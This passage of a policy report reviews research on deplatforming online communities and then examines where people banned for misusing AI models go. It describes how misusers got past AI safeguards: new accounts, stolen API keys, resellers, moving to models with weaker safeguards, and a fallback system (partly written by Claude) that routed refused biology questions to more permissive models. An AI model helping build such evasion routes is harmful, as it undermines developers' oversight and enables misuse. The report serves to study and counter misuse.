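The average had risen because casual members stayed behind, a process called self-selection. Among people with matching usernames, the most active quarter cut their posting by roughly 75%, while the least active quarter at least doubled theirs. Some of that contrast would appear in any group, since people who happen to post a lot in one period tend to post less in the next. But there is no sign that the bans made the most dedicated members more active.

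Members who changed their names could overturn this result only if they became more active while members who kept theirs became less active. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely.

### Smaller but more hostile

The two communities differed in what their members wrote. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used Perspective, a Google classifier, to score posts for toxicity from 0 to 1, and counted those above 0.8 as toxic. They scored only posts that mentioned one of the community's preoccupations, such as Democrats or communists for r/The_Donald and women or feminism for r/Incels.

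In the Trump community, the share of posts that were toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points at the move, a 42% increase over the earlier average, and then declined slowly. Among people with matching usernames who had written toxic posts both before and after the move, the toxic share of an individual's posts rose by about 32%, so the overall rise was not only due to the angriest people being the ones who moved.

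The researchers also looked for signs of radicalisation, such as hostile language and a growing use of "we" and "they". Use of "we" jumped by a third when the Trump community moved, which may indicate a stronger sense of belonging. Use of "they" fell at first and then rose steadily. After the move, members mentioned their usual targets less often but were ruder when they did.

The incel community showed no significant change in toxicity. Members whose usernames matched across platforms used about 10% more hostile words, but several other measures stayed flat or fell. Two communities are too few to show why one became more toxic and the other did not. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that r/The_Donald's members had held back because of Reddit's moderation, but r/Incels also left that moderation behind without a similar rise in toxicity.

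A banned community can become more toxic after it moves and still produce less toxic material, if enough members leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forum has 1,000 members who each post 10 times a day, and that 5% of their posts are toxic. They produce 500 toxic posts a day. After a ban, 400 of them move to a new site, where they each post 12 times a day and 8% of their posts are toxic. The community's total falls by 23%, to 384 toxic posts a day, although each remaining member now writes almost one a day instead of one every two days. At these rates, the total would exceed its old level only if at least 521 members moved.

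The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for r/The_Donald. The community kept 46% of its posting volume, and the toxic share of posts rose by 42%. If that rise applied to all posts, not only those about the community's preoccupations, the number of toxic posts fell by about a third. The restriction therefore probably reduced the volume of toxic posts even in the community where their share rose.

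The number of posts is an imperfect measure of harm. An insult that reaches a stranger on Reddit may do more damage than the same insult posted among people who already agree with it. A small, isolated group might also be more likely to plan harassment or violence, which a toxicity score would not detect. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say it is unclear whether halving a community's posts would be worth it if each member became 10% more toxic.

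### When an entire fringe site went offline

The second study, on Parler, had a much less encouraging result. Parler was a fringe platform popular with conspiracy theorists and the far right, with about 2.3 million daily users in early 2021. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January, five days after the Capitol attack, and it stayed offline until 25 February, when it found another host.

*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used records from 112,705 Americans whom the Nielsen Company pays to let it track their internet use. The tracking software recorded every visit to a site, so it captured people who only read posts as well as those who wrote them. The study covered visits to Parler and ten other fringe services, including Gab, Rumble, Telegram and 4chan.

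While Parler was offline, so many more people visited these other services that total use of fringe platforms was higher than before the shutdown. The attack had also made other people curious about such sites, so this increase alone does not show that Parler's users had moved. The researchers therefore compared 344 people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe platforms but barely used Parler. Any general surge of interest should have affected both groups.

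Parler's shutdown raised the chance that a Parler user would visit another fringe platform on a given day by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 points on phones. The chance of visiting Parler itself fell by 7.4 points on computers and 17.6 points on phones. These changes roughly cancelled out, and overall fringe activity did not fall significantly. Use of mainstream sites such as Facebook and YouTube hardly changed.

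The groups were small, so the lack of a statistically significant fall does not prove that there was none. The phone figures, for example, are consistent with a modest decline. The researchers also counted visits without knowing what people saw, so an hour of conspiracy videos and a quick message to a relative on Telegram could each count as a day of activity. But it is hard to dismiss the main finding that shutting down the site stopped people from using Parler and that many of them promptly went somewhere similar.

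### Why a community ban and a site shutdown can differ

Researchers have not agreed on whether deplatforming works, according to *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*. Some of the disagreement comes from treating different events as the same. Reddit removed two communities from a very large mainstream site, while Amazon removed a whole site whose users had already sought looser rules.

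Members of r/The_Donald ranged from committed activists to casual visitors from other parts of Reddit. When Reddit stopped them from posting there, the casual members could keep reading about sport or video games elsewhere on the site. Most of Parler's regular users had already shown some commitment by joining a fringe platform, so they were more like the heavy posters who followed r/The_Donald to its new site than like the subreddit's average member.

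Parler's users could also move to Gab, Rumble and Telegram, which were already running and full of people with similar interests. Reddit's banned communities had to start again on sites with few visitors, which probably explains much of their loss of newcomers. The Parler study could not have detected a similar loss because it followed people who were already using fringe platforms.

The studies also measured migration differently. The Reddit study counted posts on one new site per community, so it would have missed anyone who went elsewhere or read without posting. The Parler study counted visits across many sites but covered only about six weeks of exceptional political turmoil. Twitter was removing 70,000 accounts during the same days, which gave people another reason to try fringe platforms. If the researchers had followed r/The_Donald's members across ten sites, they might have found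 more who stayed active. The fringe platforms might have lost more users if the shutdown had lasted longer and happened in a quieter year.

A community's topic may also affect how much of it survives a ban. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) argue this about conspiracy forums in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, and Parler had many conspiracy theorists.

The Parler case is probably the closer parallel for AI in one important respect, because a person banned from ChatGPT, like Parler's users, can turn to services that are already running. The steep drop in newcomers that weakened r/Incels has no obvious equivalent for someone who uses a model alone. It is therefore risky to assume that an account ban will halve misuse just because r/The_Donald and r/Incels lost about half their posts.

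Parler's users lost very little by moving, since fringe sites offered much the same material, but a banned AI user may have to settle for a less capable model. The Reddit studies support the argument that friction deters people with only a passing interest in misuse, because many casual members dropped out even when a new site was easy to reach. The studies provide much less evidence about determined offenders, who would resemble the members who moved.

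## Whether people who move become more toxic and bring it back

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that after the r/The_Donald community left Reddit, a larger share of its posts were toxic, while r/Incels showed no clear change. A rise like the one in the Trump community may occur because the members who move were the most hostile ones all along. The new site may also make them worse, because nobody there removes their posts or because they now spend their time among people who share their anger. Those who still use the old site may bring the behaviour back with them, which is called spillover.

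These claims have different consequences. If a ban only separates hostile people from everyone else, it creates no new hostility. If the new site makes people more hostile, the ban causes harm outside the old site. If they then bring the behaviour back, some of that harm reaches the old site too.

### Hostile members are more likely to leave

*The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) followed 16,540 regular users of 15 popular subreddits that Reddit closed in its mass ban of June 2020. Over the next seven months, 2,577 of them (15.6%) posted no comments anywhere on Reddit. In 14 of the 15 subreddits, those who left had been more toxic before the ban than those who stayed. The people who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average, but 5% of users became over 70% more toxic.

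Cima and colleagues attribute the departures to the ban, but they had no comparison group. Di Lizia and Shevchenko found that people affected by the same purge left Reddit at about the same rate as everyone else, so many of the 2,577 who left might have done so without the ban. Some of the 5% might also have had an unusually angry few months without it.

In *Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities*, Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) studied which members of r/The_Donald and r/fatpeoplehate moved to the communities' new sites after Reddit banned both subreddits. Members who had used more toxic or emotional language on Reddit were more likely to move. For r/The_Donald, a 20% higher toxicity score was associated with an 8% higher probability of posting on the new site. Members with a wide range of interests on Reddit were less likely to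 move, presumably because they had more reasons to stay.

Some of those who moved kept posting on Reddit. In the Trump community, they tended to be less toxic than those who left Reddit altogether. The pattern for r/fatpeoplehate was similar but not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring for Reddit, since only people who use both sites can bring toxicity back.

### Whether the new site makes them worse

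Researchers have to compare the same people before and after a move to find out whether moving changes them. Monti and colleagues did this for 2,596 members of r/fatpeoplehate and 1,315 members of r/GreatAwakening, a QAnon forum that Reddit banned in 2018. All of them used the same username on Reddit and Voat. The average share of their comments that a classifier judged toxic rose from 25% to 35% in the first group and from 28% to 36% in the second.

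Toxicity rose as soon as the new communities filled up, sooner than it should have if Voat had slowly radicalised its new members. A simpler explanation is that people could now write what Reddit's moderators had stopped them from writing, and Monti and colleagues favour it for r/fatpeoplehate. They suspect that polarisation played a larger part among the QAnon followers, because toxicity rose more among those who had left Reddit completely (10.3 percentage points) than among those who still used it (7.5). Among r/fatpeoplehate users, it rose less for those who had left (5.2 points) than for the rest (10.5).

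The best-known evidence that bans make people worse comes from Gab, a fringe platform popular with the far right. In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, Ali, Saeed and colleagues (2021) took the accounts behind 29 million Gab posts and looked for suspended Twitter and Reddit accounts with the same names. A shared name can be a coincidence, so they trained a classifier to judge whether each pair of accounts belonged to one person. About 59% of the Twitter users and 76% of the Reddit users opened their Gab accounts after their last post on the site that suspended them.

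Former Reddit and Twitter users both posted more often on Gab than they had before, and the former Reddit users were also more toxic there. Among former Twitter users, about 60% were slightly less toxic on Gab and 20% were much more toxic. Ali and colleagues estimated these shares from the overall distribution of toxicity scores on each site, so the shares are only a rough guide to how individuals changed. They also had only the tweets that public archives had kept. They did not know why each account had been suspended, which matters because a spammer may react differently to losing an account than a neo-Nazi would.

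The former Twitter users went from an average of 7,764 followers on Twitter to 167 on Gab. But Jeremy Blackburn, one of the researchers, warned in Neuroscience News' *Users Banned From Social Platforms Go Elsewhere With Increased Toxicity* that the few who follow a banned person to a new site may be the hardcore group that people should worry about most, and that they then see more intense material.

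Ali and colleagues could not separate the effect of a suspension from whatever else was making people angrier at the time. In *Banned*, Mitts (2021) addressed this by tracking about 30,000 people who already had accounts on both Twitter and Gab. Between September 2020 and February 2021, Twitter suspended 2,200 of them, of whom 745 were posting on Gab. Mitts matched these people with Gab users who had posted similar amounts of hate speech but still had their Twitter accounts.

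Mitts then used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. On a hate speech index from 0 to 10, the suspended users' Gab posts went from an average of 2.62 to 3.17 in the month after suspension, a rise of 0.54. Posts by the comparison group went from 2.82 to 2.91, a rise of 0.09. The difference between the two rises, about 0.45, is the estimated effect of the suspension. The groups' slightly different starting levels do not matter, but the method assumes that without the suspensions both groups would have changed by the same amount, which nobody can observe directly.

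An increase of 0.45 is about 17% of the suspended users' earlier level. Over 90 days the estimate fell to 0.30 and was only weakly significant, so the effect may have been temporary, like the backlash that Thomas and Wahedi saw on Facebook. Gab's loose rules cannot explain the increase, because these users were posting there before Twitter suspended them. They may have been angry about the suspension, or may have started posting on Gab what they would previously have tweeted.

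The timing of Twitter's suspensions is a weakness of the study because they peaked in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, when hate speech was rising across Gab. Mitts gave the comparison users random suspension dates, which may not have fully removed the effect of that month.

Results from Gettr, a Twitter clone that opened in July 2021, partly suggest the opposite. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* compared 454 verified Gettr users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who could still use Twitter. On an average day, 53% of the banned users posted on Gettr, compared with 10% of the others. The banned users were also more loyal to Gettr. When the podcaster Joe Rogan joined in January 2022 and quit ten days later, many users left as well, but banned users who had been there since July left no faster than before.

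Yet the two groups wrote about similar subjects on Gettr and were about equally toxic. Neither group became meaningfully more toxic the longer it used the site. The users with access to both sites were more toxic on Twitter, where their median score was 0.09, compared with 0.04 on Gettr. Much of the difference seems to come from arguments with opponents, and there were hardly any opponents on Gettr. These users' tweets were most toxic when they mentioned accounts they tended to quote and comment on rather than just share, such as those of Democratic politicians.

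This conflicts with the Gab findings less than it seems to. The researchers could not retrieve the banned users' old tweets, so they could not tell whether these people had become more toxic when they first moved. The two groups also contained only verified accounts. Unverified users, whom the researchers examined separately, were more toxic than either group but showed no significant increase over time. The study can largely rule out a steady worsening during people's first months on Gettr. Together, these studies are better evidence for a fairly quick change when people lose an account or escape moderation than for a slow slide into extremism. They also suggest that the change depends on the site and that many people change little.

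### Whether they bring it back to Reddit

The main evidence for spillover comes from *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (Russo, Verginer and colleagues, 2022). The study began with about 70,000 Reddit users who had posted more than ten times in one of three forums before Reddit banned it. The forums were r/The_Donald, r/Incels and r/GenderCritical, a trans-exclusionary feminist forum banned in June 2020. Each community had moved to its own site.

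The researchers studied "co-active" users, people who posted on both Reddit and the new site after the ban. They looked for identical usernames with at least five posts on each site and excluded anyone who had joined the new site before the ban. This left 1,016 people from r/The_Donald, 286 from r/Incels and 176 from r/GenderCritical. The main results therefore depend on 1,478 people, about 2% of the original 70,000, and an equal number of matches.

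Russo and colleagues matched each co-active user with a member of the same banned forum who apparently posted only on Reddit. They first trained a model to estimate how likely each user was to join the new site, using data from before the ban on how toxic they were, how often they used angry or anxious words, how varied their interests were, how long they had belonged to the forum and how central they were to its conversations. They then paired each co-active user with the Reddit-only user whose estimated likelihood was closest.

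They used difference-in-differences to compare the pairs' posts on Reddit for 18 weeks before and after each ban. They needed this comparison because the Reddit-only users also became more toxic after the bans. Among co-active members of r/The_Donald, toxicity rose by 68%, but the net increase relative to their matches was 23%. The net increase was 41% for r/GenderCritical and 20% for r/Incels.

The table shows how much more toxicity had risen among co-active users than among their matches in each four-week period. The figures are in points, apparently on a 100-point scale.

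| Banned forum | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 | Weeks 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **r/The_Donald** | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| **r/GenderCritical** | 7.7 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| **r/Incels** | 8.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.3 |

Russo and colleagues also measured what share of each person's Reddit posting went to the 50 subreddits most similar to the banned one. This share rose from 9% to 19% among co-active members of r/The_Donald and from 15% to 50% among those from r/Incels. They found no clear effect for r/GenderCritical, perhaps because Reddit had banned many related forums on the same day, so members had nowhere similar to go.

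The researchers conclude that spillover grows with time and with exposure to the new site. The evidence that it grows with time is strongest for r/The_Donald, where the gap in toxicity widened by about 2% a week. A separate test found no statistically significant widening for the other two forums.

The researchers tested exposure only for r/The_Donald, measuring it as the share of a person's posts made on the new site. Each additional percentage point was associated with a 3.6-point rise in toxicity on Reddit. That relationship cannot hold across the whole range, because someone who did a third of their posting on the new site would exceed the maximum toxicity score. The result suggests that heavier users of the new site were more toxic on Reddit, but it is probably not a reliable measure of how much more.

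The timing is also a problem. Across the three communities, 84% of co-active users first posted on the new site between weeks 8 and 12, and only 10% earlier, but the gap in toxicity had already opened in the first four weeks. Some people may have spent those weeks reading the new site without posting. The ban may also have made certain members especially angry, which made them both ruder on Reddit and more likely to join the new site later. Matching people on their behaviour before the ban cannot rule this out, because nobody knew then how they would react.

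If the new site made people more toxic, their toxicity should have risen most after they started posting there. The r/The_Donald figures fit this fairly well, since more than half of the eventual gap appeared in the last four weeks. The r/Incels gap was as large in the first month as it ever became, which fits anger about the ban better.

Matching usernames adds some uncertainty. If some supposed Reddit-only users were posting on the new site under other names, the true effect is probably larger than the estimate. But the result may not apply to people who changed their names. The result also seems to conflict with the findings of Cima and colleagues, who saw toxicity fall slightly among the remaining users of all 15 forums they studied, including r/GenderCritical. They looked at many more r/GenderCritical users and scored their comments with a different classifier.

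Spillover from r/The_Donald therefore seems likely, but the evidence for the other two forums is weaker. Even if the estimates are right, they describe a small share of each forum's members. Russo and colleagues suggest that Reddit could make co-active users' posts less visible when it bans a community. They also worry that platforms might use their findings as an excuse to leave abusive forums alone.

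### What new arrivals did to Voat

A ban can also affect people who had nothing to do with the banned community. Voat had forums for jokes, games and technology as well as extremist ones, and it was much smaller than Reddit. Its humour forum attracted about 43,000 users in seven years, whereas Reddit's equivalent had about 250,000 active users in an average month. Even a small fraction of Reddit's banned users could overwhelm Voat.

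Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, studied six of these forums through four waves of Reddit bans. Average toxicity doubled from about 0.12 in late 2015 to 0.24 in mid-2018, then levelled off. Over Voat's lifetime, its humour forum was 1.8 times as toxic as Reddit's, while its technology forum was about as toxic as Reddit's.

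The newcomers took over by outnumbering existing users. They made up 60–80% of active users in most periods, though in most months fewer than 5% of them had as many connections as the best-connected tenth of existing users. Until 2018 they mainly replied to one another. After that the two groups mixed more, but by then many of the "existing" users had themselves arrived after earlier bans. Tomašević and colleagues therefore think a site in Voat's position would do better to limit how fast new accounts can join and post than to pursue a few conspicuous troublemakers.

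The researchers could not tell which newcomers had come from banned subreddits, and they present their results as descriptive. The turning points in toxicity were scattered between 2015 and 2020 and did not coincide with particular bans. Voat's loose rules might have made its forums more hostile anyway.

If the bans did contribute, that complicates the advice from Horta Ribeiro and colleagues to ban communities early. Members of a community without its own site may spread across the ordinary forums of a small platform. Members of r/GreatAwakening mostly went to the dedicated QAnon forums that Voat had by 2018.

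### What a toxicity score misses

Most of these findings depend on toxicity scores from classifiers, because tens of millions of posts are too many for researchers to read. Cima and colleagues ran Perspective and an open-source alternative called Detoxify on 10,000 comments and found that the two tools' scores agreed closely, though both could be making the same mistakes.

Simple changes in spelling can make toxicity classifiers miss insults. Ali and colleagues cite an example where adding a full stop in the middle of "moron" cut a sentence's Perspective score from 0.93 to 0.12. They also note that Perspective may be biased against some racial groups because it responds to individual words without accounting for context. Communities also invent coded insults. Tomašević and colleagues chose a classifier trained to recognise implied hatred, but admit that it may have missed slang peculiar to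 Voat or terms whose meaning changed over seven years.

A custom classifier can have the opposite problem. In Mitts' models, the words most associated with support for white supremacy included the hashtags for Donald Trump's campaign slogans, and those associated with hatred of Asians included "coronavirus" and "flu". Posts by ordinary Trump supporters or people complaining about the pandemic could have raised the hate speech score.

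The score also depends on whom people are talking to. The Gettr users who were ruder on Twitter held the same views on both sites, but on Twitter they had opponents to argue with. A banned community can therefore seem to improve just because everyone left in it agrees. The score does not measure how many people read a comment.

The most serious harm may not involve rude language, since people can organise an attack or spread a false claim about an election in civil terms. Toxicity on Gettr was low and stable, but false claims of election fraud circulated there after Brazil's 2022 election, and Portuguese-language activity rose in the weeks before rioters stormed government buildings in Brasília in January 2023. Blackburn pointed out that much of the planning for the Capitol attack took place on Parler, despite its relatively small audience.

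### What would count as spillover in AI

On social media, spillover returns to the site that imposed the ban. Harm from an AI model usually happens elsewhere, because people use its output on other services. Spillover in AI would therefore mean that someone who lost access to a monitored model used an unmonitored one to make harmful output, then released it on mainstream services. For example, a propagandist banned from ChatGPT might write posts with a model on their own computer and publish them on Facebook. The covert campaign against Japan's prime minister would count if the people behind it switched to another model after ChatGPT refused to help, then posted the results on mainstream sites.

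The closest equivalent to a co-active Reddit user is someone who keeps an account with a monitored service for ordinary work and uses an unmonitored model for anything that service refuses. The monitored service's developer might see nothing wrong with this customer's behaviour, whereas Reddit moderators could at least read what co-active users posted on the site.

The social explanations for worsening behaviour apply less well to AI. Someone who runs a model alone does not join a crowd that rewards cruelty, although they might if they get the model from a forum devoted to misusing it. But a model that never refuses removes a restraint, much as Voat did for people used to Reddit's moderators. If the comparison holds, any increase in harm should come soon after the switch and depend on what the new model can do and what it refuses.

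A toxicity score cannot measure this kind of spillover. An effective phishing email is polite, and so is a fake customer review. The comments that OpenAI found blaming data centres for higher electricity prices could have come from any annoyed householder. Perspective scores text, so it cannot measure the harm from a fake nude or malicious code. A score could even fall as the harm grew, if an influence operation replaced abusive human trolls with a model that wrote polite, persuasive posts.

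Better measures would include the money that fraud victims lose, the number of people who report fake images of themselves, and the number of readers a covert campaign reaches. But researchers would still have to show that the person responsible lost access to one model, used another to do the damage, and would have done less harm without the restriction. To compare banned users with similar people who kept their access, as Mitts did for Twitter and Gab, they would need records from both developers and social networks, because a developer doesn't know what the users it banned publish later, and a social network usually can't tell which model wrote a post.

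Without such records, counting how many people say online that they have switched to an uncensored model would be an unreliable way to measure movement. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) shows why. In the 90 days after Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, activity in the matching Voat community rose from 180 posts and comments to 46,750, while the share that talked about moving between the sites fell from 3.8% to 0.6%. Anyone who followed only that share would have concluded that interest in moving had collapsed. Only about a fifth of the comments flagged by a keyword search for such talk were about moving, and the search found just 13% of all comments about moving.

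## Where people banned for misusing AI go

Most of what outsiders know about people who lose access to an AI model comes from the developers that banned them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google employ investigators who look for fraud, hacking and covert propaganda among their customers, close the accounts they can link to it and publish a selection of cases. These reports describe four main ways to carry on after a ban. People can open new accounts with the same developer, use a rival's closed model, reach the original model through stolen credentials or unauthorised resellers, or run an open-weight model on their own machines.

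In the published cases, banned users often return covertly to the original model. This works better for an AI user than for a banned community, which people must be able to find. An influencer who returns to Twitter under a false name has to rebuild a following, while a ChatGPT user who does the same loses only some saved conversations.

### A new account with the same developer

In October 2024 OpenAI exposed "Stop News", a covert influence operation that a Russian marketing company apparently ran. Its websites posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the operators had returned and were using ChatGPT to praise Russia's role in Africa and criticise Ukraine on sites posing as the same outlets.

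The operators had originally relied heavily on AI-generated pictures, but they used the new accounts mostly for text, including scripts for short news videos. For the most elaborate videos, they had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed to be for another company's video generator, which OpenAI could not identify. The French government agency VIGINUM noticed that AI-generated images had become much rarer since OpenAI and Meta published reports on the operation. Publicity may have influenced the operators as much as the loss of their accounts.

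Few people saw the results. In August 2025 the operation's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four reposts. One video reached 63,300 views, but OpenAI found no sign that it had spread further. The operation may never have had much of an audience, so these figures don't show that the ban worked. OpenAI originally credited it with partnerships with British websites, but other researchers later found that these were probably fictional.

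People can also return very quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifiers blocked a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such research can help develop vaccines, and Anthropic does not accuse the scientists of intending harm, but the application named a military research institute as the site of the work.

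Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the network that disguised where the platform's requests came from. The operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists could still use Claude through other companies, under arrangements that gave Anthropic no record of what they wrote.

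Both operators were unusually well prepared because they had got round a regional block before they were banned, so they already knew how to obtain access under false pretences. A student whom OpenAI bans for a first offence may find it harder to return, or may not try.

Some users keep spare accounts. One person in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts while producing at least 1,500 fake headlines and 300 false stories in support of the Awami League, a political party. Alibaba, which was using Claude's answers to train its own models, had two large pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic closed the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

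Developers try to recognise returning users by their behaviour, since their names and email addresses will be new. After closing the Bangladeshi accounts, Anthropic said it expected further attempts and had built detectors for the operation's patterns of behaviour. It can also require users who show signs of abuse to verify their identity, and it bans those who don't. These measures make returning harder, as the friction argument requires, but it is unclear how many people they stop.

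### A rival's closed model

The best-known case of a banned user moving to a rival is that of the actor behind "A2Z", an influence operation that OpenAI disrupted in 2024. In March 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation that had used Claude, and OpenAI recognised the same actor from the details. OpenAI called this a striking example of how threat actors "can hop between models".

Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* took the connection as a sign that the actor was using both tools, which also fits the public facts. In that case, OpenAI's ban removed one of two models the actor already had. If the actor started using Claude only after the ban, the ban moved the misuse to a competitor. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without knowing when the actor opened the first Claude account.

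A later case from Kenya is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on ChatGPT, and the tip led Anthropic to someone using Claude to write political posts in batches of 50. The posts looked like the opinions of ordinary Kenyans and praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. They do not seem to have reached anyone outside a small network of fake accounts and paid local influencers. The offender had apparently both returned to ChatGPT and used Claude.

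Both cases ended with a second developer closing the person's accounts. This somewhat supports the friction argument, because a person who moves to another large American developer is still monitored and may leave traces that the two companies can compare. The argument depends on the companies sharing what they know and on the new developer being willing to act.

The evidence on why people switch is clearer. In 2026, staff at the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model by collecting its answers. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and the staff eventually gave up. According to Anthropic, they then chose its older model Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Zhipu's staff could still use Fable, but someone who has lost an account might compare the alternatives in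 the same way.

The Zhipu case also shows that people can switch to another model from the same developer. A researcher working on highly pathogenic bird flu spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages with Claude, all with two of Anthropic's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The classifiers on its stronger models would have blocked the work. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. The restriction probably reduced the harm in this case, even though the researcher kept using Claude.

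The platform for life scientists went further and split its requests between AI developers. Before the ban, its operator had already built a fallback that sent a request to a competitor's model whenever Claude refused it. After the ban, the operator changed the system to send sensitive biology questions straight to more permissive models. A test of the new version failed if any such question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the operator had presented as a way to deal with unnecessary refusals.

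This may be the best-documented example of displacement in the developers' reports. Unlike a community that leaves Reddit, the scientists kept using Claude for some of their work, including editing papers about the chikungunya research, but took their most sensitive questions elsewhere. A count of users would miss this shift. Counting harmful requests would be more useful, but no single company receives all of them.

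### Stolen keys and unauthorised resellers

A thief with a stolen API key can use a model in the customer's name and at the customer's expense, or sell the key to other criminals. In every case Anthropic describes, the thieves took the keys from customers, not from Anthropic's own systems.

The longest documented use of stolen keys was a hacking campaign in spring 2026 against European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. One French-speaking person ran it for a month entirely on stolen Claude keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacker took membership records, records of political opinions and a mailbox of 15,000 messages, then built a search engine that let visitors search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

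People suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another criminal, who had targeted hotel booking systems, stole keys from a company that supplies AI services and then attacked about thirty other AI companies in roughly four days. This person wanted access to an unreleased version of Claude but never got it.

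None of these people is known to have turned to stolen keys because of a ban. They might have preferred stolen keys anyway, since the keys were free and hid who was responsible. But the cases show that a banned user with the right skills or contacts could do the same. They also show a limit of account bans, because when Anthropic disables a stolen key, it mainly inconveniences the rightful owner if the thief has others.

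People without those skills can pay a reseller, which buys or steals access and passes it on. Anthropic found one that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Its operators logged in through the same intermediary computers as a group of fake accounts that Anthropic had already banned, so the reseller may have been a continuation of that business. One customer used it to write, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox.

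A reseller's customers can all look like one user to the developer. If the developer bans the reseller's account, the customers all lose access at once, and each may have to find another supplier. But the reseller has a strong commercial reason to replace the account before its customers notice, so the ban may only briefly interrupt their service.

Customers also have no reliable way to know which model is answering them. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole the login details of anyone who had a real Anthropic account. Someone who bought this service after losing access to Claude would have thought they were using Claude again.

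Moonshot AI passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as those of its own Kimi models. It used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek also secretly sent some of its customers' requests to Claude. A person who left Claude for either company might therefore have kept using it without knowing. Even if researchers could find banned users, asking them which model they use now might give the wrong answer.

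### An open-weight model on their own machines

The campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi at first seems the best example of someone replacing a closed model with an open-weight one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit her. The user made the request in mid-October 2025, shortly before Takaichi became prime minister and after she had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia.

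The user's six-part draft plan included spreading hostile comments about Takaichi, sending politicians complaints that seemed to come from foreign residents, and stirring up anger about living costs and American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign that followed five of the six parts. OpenAI then found matching posts and cartoons on X, YouTube, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, none of which seemed to come from its models.

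OpenAI banned the account only after the campaign went ahead. Until then, the user could still use ChatGPT, and did so for office work. Refusing the request did not stop a determined organisation, but the case does not show what people do after losing an account.

The case is also only loosely connected to open-weight models. In other reports, the user described a wider programme of what Chinese officials called "cyber special operations", which included locally run AI. One monthly report claimed that teams in the user's province had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this claim, which was not specifically about the Takaichi campaign.

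Some AI tool probably replaced ChatGPT for part of the work, because a Pixiv account that posted the campaign's cartoons had labelled four out of five of them as AI-generated. The tool could have been a local model or a commercial service. The organisers may also have written much of the text themselves, since 300 people in one province worked on such operations, according to the user.

The posts that OpenAI found attracted almost no attention. No video on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views, most posts on X had no likes or replies, and the most popular cartoon on Pixiv had 108 views. According to the user's own report, social networks had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within a few days, which explains this failure better than ChatGPT's refusal does.

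Another case in the same OpenAI report supports that explanation. A Russian operation had ChatGPT write seven posts in one batch, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different names. An account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views for its post, while one with 827 followers got 57. The same model wrote both posts, so the gap in views probably came from the size of each account's audience. Losing a place to publish may therefore damage this kind of propaganda more than losing access to a model.

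Anthropic has firmer evidence of a local model that kept running after a ban. A consultant, probably based in Mali's capital, used Claude to build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service. The system was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards across all three national mobile networks and to write a file on any phone number without checking for a court order. It ran on the service's own computers with a local language model, so closing the consultant's account stopped further development with Claude but did not affect the system already in use.

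The Malian design already included the local model before the ban, so nobody had to move. The case also shows a limit that Reddit's bans do not have, because an AI developer cannot remove software, plans or text that a banned user has saved. A group in Yemen that had used Claude to develop missile guidance software likewise kept a simulation toolkit that worked offline.

Criminals' claims about local models can mislead. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) investigated Xanthorox, a service for hackers that its sellers advertised as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI". The service was actually a set of open-source programs connected to several commercial AI products, including Google's Gemini. Google closed the accounts and projects it had identified, and concluded that threat actors struggle to build their own models and depend on established ones.

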